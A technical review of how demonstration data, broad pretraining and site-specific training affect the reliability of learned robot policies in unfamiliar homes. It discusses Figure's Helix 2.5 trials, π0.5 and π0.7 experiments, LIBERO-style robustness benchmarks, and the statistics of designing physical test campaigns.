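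*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise found that choosing recordings by intuitive quality scores sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. A team should therefore judge a filter by comparing a policy trained on the recordings the filter keeps with one trained on a random selection of the same size, preferably with several seeds for each.

Selecting for variety can work too. In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) chose the most varied subset of each dataset, comparing images, robot states and actions together. On three of four physical tasks, policies trained on the subset performed better than those trained on the full dataset. In the simulated nut task, the advantage over random selection was clearer with skilled operators' recordings than with those of mixed skill. The measure combines variety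 of scene with variety of movement, so these results don't contradict the case for consistent movement.

### What to tell the operators

The evidence supports varying the situation widely and keeping the method consistent within each situation. Shi and colleagues' pretraining experiments support the wide variation. With the same amount of data, the average score was 0.33 when the sample was limited to a few scenes, 0.36 when it was limited to relevant tasks, and 0.46 when it was spread over everything.

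A consistent method can include different movements for different situations. In two of four further tasks that Qian and colleagues simulated, the robot needed its left arm for some object positions and its right arm for others, so the researchers started from one demonstration for each arm. The reason for each choice should be visible to the camera. Operators could agree to pass the vase on the left unless something blocks that side, and to grip a mug by its handle whenever the handle is within reach. The same applies to recoveries, since a dropped mug is a new situation with its own agreed response.

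A team should loosen the rule when it has few demonstrations or a hard task. It can train a first policy on uniform movements and test it in familiar set-ups. If the policy already does well, more approach paths will probably hurt. If it often fails, the team can add a moderate range of approaches and compare the results. No study gives a success rate at which to switch, and Luo's peak of 3.3 comes from one task on one arm. The team can still use Geometric Entropy to check whether a new batch of recordings is more varied than the last, because its value settles after 50 to 100 demonstrations.

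Most of this evidence comes from conditions close to the training data. Park's simulated trials drew object positions from the same range as the demonstrations, and the physical trials used the same four tasks. Qian's tests also used only the simulated tasks that supplied the data. Shi and colleagues did change the objects and surroundings, but they were testing speed.

Uniform demonstrations may therefore produce better results in these tests than in customers' homes. If every operator passes to the left of the vase, the policy has no example to follow in a kitchen with a wall on that side. For some recordings, the team can put a box to the left of the vase and have every operator go right.

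## Choosing between broad pretraining and training at each site

A small, narrow task dataset can be enough if the policy was pretrained broadly or if the demonstrations were recorded where the robot will work. For example, if every demonstration passes a vase on the left, a robot may still succeed in a kitchen with a wall on that side if its policy was first pretrained on data from thousands of other rooms. Pretraining then supplies the variety that the demonstrations lack. The team could instead record the demonstrations in that kitchen, with every operator passing on the right, so that the robot encounters little that the recordings don't cover.

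Physical Intelligence notes that the impressive robot demonstrations of recent years often used training data from the test scene or one very like it. The humanoid maker Figure did the same with Helix 02, a model it released in January 2026, then switched to broad pretraining for its successor, Helix 2.5.

### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do chores there without new training, as its founder Adcock (2026) announced. The fullest account is PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), in Korean. Figure collected no data in the homes and set aside the test toys, towels and bedding in advance. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the task data. The robot used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had.

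Figure pretrained one network on video of people doing everyday tasks, then fine-tuned it separately for tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, using data collected outside the 30 test homes. It used the same three policies in every home, without further training. The test was therefore zero-shot for homes and objects but not for tasks.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. It had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, or fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both corners of a duvet to the top of the bed and smooth the duvet. There were time limits, such as one minute per toy and three per towel, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure ran the same trials with an identical network that had the same task data but no pretraining:

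| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

These are the company's own figures, and its text rounds the lower total to 9%.

Scoring only whole tasks makes the robot look worse at each step than it is, and makes the benefit of pretraining look larger. Suppose the robot succeeds or fails with each of 14 toys independently. A 40% chance of tidying them all then means about a 94% chance with each toy, because $0.937^{14}\approx 0.40$, and the 5% chance without pretraining means about 81% per toy. Pretraining raised the number of completed rooms eightfold, but on this estimate it cut failures per toy by about two thirds, from 19% to 6%. The estimate is rough because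 a dark room or a narrow gap would affect many toys at once.

Two people in the industry read the 56% as a failure, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in Chinese. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday, argued that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the 183 failed trials. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, said the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalise. In his view, a system that generalises works every time in a new place.

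Zhao's point is hard to dispute, but Ensslen treats every failure as a failure to generalise. A robot can also fail because the chore is hard anywhere. Comparing success in new homes with success in a home where the robot trained would help separate the two causes, and Figure has a similar comparison. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained and tested an earlier Helix 02 policy in one place, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate on the same task across 30 new homes with half as much task data. If a policy trained on site did no better, many of the 183 failures may have come from the difficulty of the chores. The comparison involves only one task and an older model, though, so it can't show how well Helix 2.5 would have done with data from the test homes.

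The homes may also have been easier than most. According to 极客公园, they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) points out that rented homes may lack the clutter of a family's living room, such as Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa.

### What the robot learned from human video

The pretraining data came from Index, a collection that Figure builds by paying people to film themselves at work and at home. By late August 2026, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. Every 1,000 hours covers 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Software discards any segment too similar to ones already accepted, then rebalances the rest by task. It would discard most of the footage from a collector who wiped the same table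 all day, as the worker at Tesla did.

Infobae reports that none of the three test chores makes up more than 1.90% of the Index data. The dataset was therefore not built around folding towels, but even a small share of it is many hours of video. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If the same share held for raw uploads, one day could bring in up to about 800 hours of a single chore, more than twice the total length of DROID, a dataset that took 50 people a year to collect. The network had probably seen many towels and beds in many rooms before Figure trained it on the three chores.

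The comparison in the table is a clean test of whether Index helps, because only the pretraining differed. It does not show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining, because the control network started from random values. Helix 02 had started from a model already trained on images and text, and most companies today would start from a VLA. A company choosing between models would want to see a VLA tested with the same task data in the same homes.

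Figure also reports that its models improve predictably with more human video. It trained four models on growing portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling, and Figure forecast the largest run's error almost exactly from the smaller runs. This is encouraging, but Figure measured error on held-back recordings, not success on a robot. It would need to run all four models in the 30 homes to show that doubling the video also raises the 56%.

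### When a few hours of video are enough

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video helps only if the model has already learned from varied robot data, which seems to conflict with Figure's conclusion. They recorded people doing tasks with a camera on the head and one on each wrist. They then used software to reconstruct each hand's position in three dimensions, and treated the hand's path as if it were a robot gripper's. The software couldn't reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the policy learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

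The team fine-tuned versions of π0.5 whose pretraining data varied by different amounts. Adding human video brought no benefit to versions pretrained with none of the robot data or a quarter of its variety. It clearly helped those pretrained with three quarters or all of the variety, and data from other types of robot increased the gains further. Without varied pretraining, the network's internal values for human and robot recordings were completely different, which may explain why what it learned from one did not carry over to the other. The two sets of values came to overlap as the variety grew.

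Yet Helix 2.5 had no pretraining on robot data. Scale probably explains the difference. Kareer and colleagues added three to five hours of human video per task during fine-tuning, while Figure pretrained on a vast collection of video and then used task data to adapt the model to its robot. A humanoid with five-fingered hands is also closer to a person than a pair of two-fingered grippers is, which may make the video easier to use. For a company with only a few hours of video, the finding by Kareer and colleagues applies, which means starting from a model already trained on data from many robots and places.

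Scale, a data company, tried this with π0.5. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, fine-tuned one policy on five hours of robot demonstrations and another on the same five hours plus five hours of people doing the same tasks:

| Task | Scenes | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects into a container | familiar | 70% | 60% |
| Objects into a container | new | 20% | 40% |
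| Cup onto a saucer | familiar | 65% | 55% |
| Cup onto a saucer | new | 30% | 45% |

Doriwala and colleagues call the results conclusive, which seems too strong. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each. With so few trials, a rise from 20% to 40% could be due to chance. The second policy also had twice as much data, so part of its advantage might have come from having five more hours of data, whatever the data contained. But the pattern is plausible, because earlier experiments found the same trade-off between performance in familiar scenes and in new ones.

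### Pretraining without fine-tuning for each task

If pretraining is broad enough, a team may not need a separate dataset for each task. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a 2026 Physical Intelligence model that did about as well as policies specially trained for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, without any extra training on those tasks. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, the model also followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 did.

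The model's training data included failed attempts, poor demonstrations and recordings of earlier models at work. Ordinary behaviour cloning would train the model to imitate all of these equally. To prevent that, people scored the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. During training, the model received these labels and the length of the recording as part of its instructions. In use, the instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast speed. The model can therefore learn from mistakes, such as what a dropped shirt looks like and what happens next, without being instructed to repeat them.

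Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry data sorted by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, and on all of it. Without labels, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse, as happened to the Hugging Face team with its shirts. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. A team can therefore keep weaker recordings for their variety, provided it can pay for the labelling and its model is large enough to use the labels.

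Variety of tasks mattered more than the amount of data. When the team removed the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on short new tasks dropped substantially. Removing a random 20% reduced it far less. π0.7 still often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or tasks it has never done with that robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a large dataset they can't always tell whether a task is truly new.

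The model also allows a kind of training at the site that takes less work. A person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar job one step at a time, for example by telling it to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato and put it inside. The team then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did the job about as well as it had with a human coach. Nobody had to steer the robot through a demonstration of these jobs. Coaching works only if the robot can already do each step, so it would not help with a door knob the gripper can't turn.

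Sunday, which makes the two-armed wheeled robot Memo, reports the highest success rate in unfamiliar homes. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, with the same version of the model in every home. Sunday trained its first model, ACT-1, on about 10 million episodes of chores that people wearing instrumented gloves recorded in more than 500 homes, according to humanoid.guide. eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* describes how Memo uses a 3D map to find its way in a new home, so it still needs some information about the site, though no demonstrations.

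Each of Memo's trials involved one garment, while each trial for Figure's robot involved four towels, which it also had to put in a basket. If we again roughly assume that each item succeeds or fails independently, Figure's 62% corresponds to about 89% per towel, and Memo's 99.1% to about 96% for four garments in a row. Both adjustments narrow the gap, but Memo remains ahead. Sunday worked on one kind of task until the robot was reliable, while Figure's three chores required a humanoid to walk around furniture. A robot can therefore be highly reliable in unfamiliar homes on at least one chore, which Ensslen's argument seems to exclude.

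### Whether narrow fine-tuning undoes the pretraining

Fine-tuning changes the network to reduce its error on the new recordings. If those all come from one kitchen, training gives the network no reason to keep what it knew about other kitchens, and the changes may overwrite it. The usual protection is to keep some earlier data in the mixture, so that training minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{old}}$$

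where $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ are the errors on the new and the earlier data, and $\alpha$ is the share of training given to the earlier data. Kareer and colleagues set it at one half. Their earlier data consisted of robot recordings of the most similar task, which they included so that the model would keep its original abilities. They did not report what happened without it.

The most direct evidence that further training can damage a pretrained policy comes from *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, where training with a single object at first made the policy worse on other objects. Scale's results also suggest damage. After fine-tuning on five hours of robot data, π0.5 succeeded 35 to 50 percentage points less often in new scenes than in familiar ones, although it was designed to work in new homes. But without a test of π0.5 before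 fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the model lost the ability to handle new scenes or never had it on that pair of arms.

Helix 2.5 is evidence that the damage is not inevitable. Figure fine-tuned it for each chore, and it still worked in homes that the task data did not include. But each policy was for a single chore, and Figure did not report testing whether the bed-making policy could still do anything else. Sunday goes further, claiming that a single fine-tuning example can teach its model a new behaviour that carries over to other homes. If this holds for many behaviours, a tiny dataset may be safer than a medium-sized narrow one, since training on it is likely to change the network less.

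Until someone measures this properly, a team can check its own model by running the same few tasks before and after fine-tuning, in scenes unlike the new data. If the success rate falls, the team can raise $\alpha$ or stop training earlier.

### Recording where the robot will work

The older approach to unfamiliar homes was to train the robot quickly in each one. Dobb-E (2023) reduced this training to about 20 minutes per task. A person recorded five minutes of demonstrations in the home using a hand-held gripper with a phone attached, and the system then spent 15 minutes adapting its policy. The robot succeeded 81% of the time across 109 tasks in 10 homes. This approach still depended on some pretraining, because the image encoder had already learned from 13 hours of recordings in 22 New York homes.

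RialTo (2024) used a simulator to supplement a few real demonstrations recorded at the site. The user scanned the scene to build a simulated copy, where the policy started from those demonstrations and practised by trial and error. The software could move objects and disturb the robot thousands of times in the copy without breaking anything, and the policy then handled such changes better in the real scene. This helps when the demonstrations cover too few starting positions or don't show recoveries, but only within the scanned scene, and only as well as the simulator reproduces contact between objects.

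Helix 02 shows what training on site can achieve with a much more capable robot. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions in a continuous four-minute run. Infobae reports that the model also ran a logistics task autonomously for 200 hours. The model's training data came from the places where it worked, so the video provides little evidence of how well it would perform in a different kitchen.

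Recording on site no longer requires a robot. Kareer and colleagues tested tasks that included tidying a spice rack and the top of a dresser in homes where the robot had never trained. They filmed a person doing each task for three hours in the target home and added the video to the robot data. Success rose from 32% to 71% on the spice rack and from 25% to 50% on the dresser. For the dresser, the video was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of robot data from the home.

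Kareer and colleagues deliberately picked two tasks that π0.5 handled badly in a new home. That choice explains why their result differs from the experiment in which π0.5, after training in about a hundred other places, did as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. Data from the site seems to help most where the pretrained model falls short, so a company should test the model in a customer's home before recording anything there. Three hours of filming per task is too much to ask of most households, and the team did not report how much of the benefit would remain with 15 minutes of filming.

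### Adapting the workplace to the robot

A business can also reduce variety by changing the site. It can fix the table height, bolt down the camera, keep the lighting constant, and deliver parts in trays that hold them in the same position. The robot then works in the conditions shown in its narrow demonstrations. The bread robot was reliable under such conditions, and a workplace that could guarantee them would not need demonstrations on other tablecloths.

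Factories are well suited to this approach. BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used Figure's previous robot for ten months in 2025 to place sheet-metal parts for welding. The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage for the trial. These changes were more for safety and communication than for training, but they show that a factory will rebuild part of a line around a robot. Families are unlikely to accept similar constraints at home, such as keeping mugs in marked positions.

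A standardised set-up fails when nobody maintains it. Doriwala and colleagues spent hours investigating very poor results before they found that someone had bumped the camera mount and shifted the view slightly. A site that relies on a fixed set-up needs a quick check at the start of each shift, such as comparing the camera's view with a saved reference image. It also needs a rule for when the robot should stop, because if a supplier changes the boxes, a policy trained on the old ones will keep running.

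### Comparing the options

| Option | Data from each site | When the site changes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining, task data from elsewhere | None, or a map | Usually no retraining, but more failures on unusual items | Many varied homes |
| Training at the site | Minutes to hours per task | New recordings | One site, or a few valuable ones |
| Pretraining plus some site data | Only for tasks that fail | New recordings for those tasks | Dozens of sites with some odd features |
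| Standardised workplace | None after the first, if sites are true copies | Staff restore the set-up or the robot stops | Factories and chains of identical shops |

The number of customers matters because pretraining is mostly a fixed cost, while a company pays for site training again at every address. Let $F$ be the cost of pretraining, $s$ the cost of training at one site, and $r$ the number of times each site changes enough to need new training. Pretraining becomes cheaper when the number of sites exceeds

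$$n^*=\frac{F}{s\,(1+r)}$$

if the pretrained robot needs no work on site. Suppose a visit costs $500 and each home needs two more visits later, after a new dishwasher and a move, say. Index's $15 million in payments to contributors would then pay off at 10,000 homes. Payments are a small part of the bill, however. Figure has also signed an agreement with an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing, 极客公园 reports, and recovering that alone would take more than two million homes.

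Few companies have to pay for pretraining. Scale started from π0.5, which is openly available, and a hospital or a small robot maker can do the same. Such a team mainly has to decide how much site data to add. The calculation also leaves out failures. A pretrained robot that finishes 56% of its chores costs nothing to install, but someone has to finish the other 44%, and most customers would probably prefer to pay for a visit to train it on site.

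Both options raise privacy concerns. Training at the site sends recordings of a customer's home to the company, and RialTo's scan or Memo's map reveals the home's layout even if no person appears in it. In pretraining, paid volunteers make most of the recordings, but their videos can include people who haven't volunteered. Figure encourages people to film themselves serving guests in a café or working in an office, where customers and colleagues may be in view.

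A person may be watching through a robot's cameras even if the robot needs no training on site. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, lets owners schedule a remote expert to supervise chores the robot can't yet do alone. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses those recordings. A company should ask separately for permission to use the recordings as training data, because a customer who accepts help with the dishwasher has not necessarily agreed to supply demonstrations for other people's robots.

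## Testing before release, and what the tests miss

A company needs to know before release how often its robot will fail at customers' sites. The easiest test is to run the robot where operators recorded its demonstrations, but that test cannot reveal narrow training. A policy that looks for the bread roll and one that repeats a fixed reach both succeed when the roll is in its usual spot. Another thousand trials at that spot would have measured the bread robot's 97% success rate more precisely, but would not have shown that the rate fell to 30 to 40% with a new tablecloth, object or position.

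Suppose customers' homes fall into several kinds, where kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all homes and the robot succeeds there at a rate $s_i$. The success rate across all customers is then

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

A test under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded measures the robot's performance in only one kind of home, which may be a kind that hardly any customer has.

Academic tests can have the same flaw. Most VLA developers report scores on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals of its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore score above 90% by replaying movements it has memorised.

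The team altered the tasks to see whether policies were doing this. One task was to put salad dressing in a basket. When alphabet soup stood where the dressing normally was, the robot picked up the soup, and when nothing stood there, it closed its gripper on air. It still fetched the dressing when its instruction was a string of random letters. Some scores fell from above 90% to zero, mostly when the team moved objects or changed the task. π0 and OpenVLA, an older VLA, failed every time once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

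### Changing one factor at a time

A more useful test begins with baseline trials under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded, then changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. If the success rate falls, the team knows which change caused it. The team should record the size of each change, because turning a camera 2 degrees is a different test from turning it 20 degrees. It should also repeat a few baseline trials between conditions, in case someone has bumped the camera.

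The number of trials depends on how small a drop the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a success rate $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. A drop from 90% to 50% takes about 17 per condition, but a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200. Twenty trials will therefore expose a policy that collapses under new lighting, but will probably miss one that gets slightly worse.

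Simulators make large tests of this kind affordable. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus*, which changes seven factors of the LIBERO tasks one at a time, and ran it on ten VLAs in October 2025. Modest changes took some models from about 95% to below 30%. A year later, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *RoboSeed* that a newer model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, although it had trained only on the standard tasks. These are the success rates for two of the older models and ABot-M0:

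| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% |
| Camera view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 94.9% |

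All three models score almost equally well when nothing changes. Other recent models score higher overall. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% without any training on the variants, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a model that scores 99.0% on standard LIBERO.

Camera view and starting pose are still common weak points, though models differ in which is worse. The model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scores 73.5% with new starting poses but 41.5% with new camera views. Much of the camera problem comes from missing data. When *ZimaBlue* added LIBERO-Plus's own varied training set to its model's training data, success with new views rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. After such training, the benchmark no longer tests the model on unfamiliar kinds of change.

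The size of the change also matters. LIBERO-Plus grades its variants by difficulty, and the success rate of the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) fell from 80.4% at the easiest level to 53.3% at the hardest.

A wrist camera helps considerably. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of trials with new scene-camera views. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera completely, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

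A model's score can also hold steady under reworded instructions because the model is ignoring them. Rewording the instructions barely lowered several models' scores, but when Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks also hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, models still tended to fetch the soup, and success dropped almost to zero. A test with reworded instructions therefore needs a companion test in which the new instruction calls for a different action.

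The order of the rows also does not hold for every robot. Background changes did little harm here, but the bread robot failed in most trials with new tablecloths. Most of the LIBERO models were pretrained on much broader data, but broad pretraining does not always protect against new backgrounds.

### When the robot itself differs

The robot a customer receives differs from the one in the laboratory, and its parts shift and wear. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-RIG* to test the effect of such differences. It leaves every LIBERO task unchanged and alters one of 11 properties of the hardware, such as the camera mount, the height of the table or the wear on the gripper pads. Each change comes in five sizes, which range from 2 to 25 degrees for the camera's angle.

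Across eight vision-language-action models, average success was 93.2% on the unaltered robot and 91.4% with the smallest changes to it. Success fell to 76.7% with medium changes and 50.9% with the largest. Moving the scene camera to a new mount lowered success the most, cutting it roughly in half when the change was medium-sized.

Some faults leave the camera images unchanged. If the calibration between camera and arm is off by 10 degrees, the arm moves in slightly the wrong direction on every command, so a 30-centimetre movement ends about 5 centimetres from its target. Training on varied images doesn't help with this. Extra training on LIBERO-Plus variants raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 59.0% to 78.7% when the camera moved, but its score with the calibration fault was 66.3%, compared with 67.3% without the extra training.

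A model called X-VLA performed almost as well with the calibration fault as without it, probably because it commands where the hand should be instead of how far it should move from its present position. Each new command then corrects some of the remaining error. But it scored only 29.5% with the camera in a new position, so a company can't infer one kind of robustness from another.

Cui and colleagues used one simulated arm and only ten tasks in each group, and changed one property at a time, so the exact percentages may not apply to a physical product. Still, the results are a good reason to run release tests on several units, including one with months of wear, not just on the unit the developers look after.

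### Larger changes, and how far to trust a simulator

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates training and test conditions more strictly. The company recorded demonstrations in a simulated booth with green screens. It then tested policies in similar conditions and in ones with new objects, layouts, instructions, backgrounds or hardware, depending on the task. The strongest policy, the company's own, fell from 53.9% in the similar conditions to 34.3% in the new ones, and π0.5 fell from 26.1% to 16.1%.

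The drop was much larger in three tasks that required the robot to drive from one place to another. Only the backgrounds and the look of the tables changed, but the success rate of the company's policy fell from 58.3% to 5.0%, and that of π0.5 fell from 29.2% to 0.8%. When moving fruit to a basket, the company's policy picked up the fruit in 39 of 40 trials in familiar settings and 31 of 40 in changed ones. It placed the fruit in the basket in 36 of the familiar trials but only 3 of the changed ones, so a test that measured only grasping would have missed most of the problem.

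The company also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, control the robot with step-by-step commands. The model completed 36.2% of the tabletop tasks in the changed conditions, slightly more than the best policy trained on the demonstrations. It did better on tasks that needed reasoning and worse on those that needed skilled movement. The simulation paused while the model made each decision, which took more than 30 seconds, so the model was still too slow to be useful for these jobs.

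Trained policies struggle even more when the task changes. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies on household chores with a simulated humanoid. The best overall succeeded 80.2% of the time on tasks it had trained on, 25.2% on new tasks in familiar scenes, and 8.2% when both the task and the scene were new. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test policies trained on real robot data on 120 new tasks, and the best, π0.5, completed 28.0%.

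These low scores partly reflect the simulators. X Square Robot trained a policy only on physical demonstrations, then compared its simulated and physical results on eight tasks. The success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across five ordinary tasks, but 0.74 when three tasks requiring precision were included. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of physical trials and in none of the simulated ones. Even where the rates were close, the behaviour differed. In simulation, the robot usually needed many tries to pick up a spoon that it picked up at once in reality.

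Simulation is good for comparing versions of a policy and finding factors that deserve a physical test, but it is a poor source for the success rate a company gives its customers. *RoboChallenge*, a project for large-scale tests on physical robots, calls testing on real machines "indispensable" (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

### Choosing which physical trials to run

Papers often report fewer than 15 physical trials per task, according to Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. They looked for a way to learn more from each trial. They fine-tuned the robot policy π0 on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They then tested it with the object at 121 grid positions, three table heights and three camera positions, running every combination the arm could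 reach. This took 2,331 trials, more than 700 for each task. Each trial lasted about a minute, including setup for the next.

The team used the full results to replay the test and check how well a much smaller number of trials would have predicted those results. The method begins with 30 random trials. A statistical model uses these to predict the score for every remaining combination and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of each prediction. The simplest version then tests the combination with the largest $\sigma(x)$, updates the model and repeats. The best version trains several small networks on the results so far, then picks combinations where each network's prediction is confident but the predictions disagree.

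With a budget of 100 trials, this method typically matched the accuracy of random testing while using 20 to 40 fewer trials. The savings might be larger with more factors, but the team did not test that.

The policy did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had trained on equal numbers of demonstrations at both heights, so counting demonstrations would not have revealed the gap. When two factors changed together, the drop in performance was roughly the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that testing single factors can give a fair first estimate for combinations. Position mattered most, followed by camera view and then table height, but the comparison is uneven because the new positions were about 6 inches from the training area, while the new table height was only 1 inch from a familiar one.

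A company can also have other people choose the test conditions. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes chose their own tasks and places, and compared policies in pairs without knowing which was which. *RoboArena* reports that more than 600 of these comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional testing at a central site. But the method ranks policies relative to each other, so the best of the seven may still be too unreliable to sell.

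*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a newer project, RoboColosseum, which plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including failures. A company could then see under which conditions similar robots had failed before it wrote its own test.

### What a clean result can hide

Suppose a robot completes 60 trials in varied homes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 straight successes is $(1-p)^{60}$. That chance is still 5% when $p$ is 4.9%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate near 5%. At that rate, a robot that does ten tasks a day would fail about once every two days.

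As a rough guide, $n$ trials without a failure rule out failure rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot doing ten tasks a day fails less than once a month would take about 900 trials without a failure. Fifteen trials without a failure, which is more than many papers run, are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%.

Rare kinds of home are even easier to miss. If 2% of homes have a glass table that confuses the robot's cameras, the chance that a random sample of 30 homes includes none of them is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. Among 1,000 customers, about 20 will have such a table. The company would need to visit 149 homes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, testers may dismiss a couple of failures there as bad luck.

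Testing is also harder because conditions vary in combination. Six factors with five levels each, such as five table heights and five kinds of lighting, make $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations. Trying each one once, at a minute per trial, would take about 260 hours, and one trial would give little evidence of how reliable the robot is under those conditions.

A team can test far fewer combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes 25 set-ups, including the baseline. An orthogonal array, a standard statistical design, also takes 25, but it includes every pair of levels from any two factors at least once. It can catch a failure that needs both a high table and dim light, which changing one factor at a time would miss. But it covers at most a fifth of the possible combinations of any three factors, so it will often miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

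### Why trials in the same home count for less

The calculation for 60 clean trials assumed that each trial gave fresh information. Trials in one home share its lighting, furniture and floor, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with the within-home correlation $\rho$. At 0, one trial's result says nothing more about the next trial in that home, and at 1, all trials in a home have the same result. With $m$ trials in each home and $n$ in total, the test carries about as much information as

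$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials.

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 had 420 trials in 30 homes, or 14 per home if they were evenly spread. Assuming a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.2 between results in the same home, those trials gave about as much information as 117 independent ones. The margin of error around the 56% success rate would then grow from about ±5 percentage points to ±9.

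Running more trials in the same homes soon adds little information. With $\rho$ at 0.2, each home can contribute at most as much information as five independent trials, so 30 homes can contribute at most 150 trials' worth. The same 420 trials spread over 90 homes would be worth about 242 independent trials. A team should therefore usually spend less time in each home when testing than when recording demonstrations.

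An average can also hide how failures are distributed among customers. A 5% failure rate could mean that every customer sees an occasional dropped towel, or that the robot works perfectly in 95% of homes and never works in the rest. In the second case, 50 of 1,000 customers would have a useless machine. The company should check the results for each home to find out which is happening.

### Errors that more trials do not correct

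All of these calculations assume that the test homes are a random sample of customers' homes, which they rarely are. Employees offer their own flats, or the company rents places that are easy to reach and have room for a robot and a film crew.

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in tidy homes and 60% in cluttered ones. If a fifth of the test homes are cluttered, its success rate in testing will be about 84%. If three fifths of customers' homes are cluttered, its success rate there will be about 72%. Running ten times as many trials in the same mix of test homes would make the 84% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 72%. A site survey can help, because the company can choose test homes in the proportions the survey found, or weight the results to match them.

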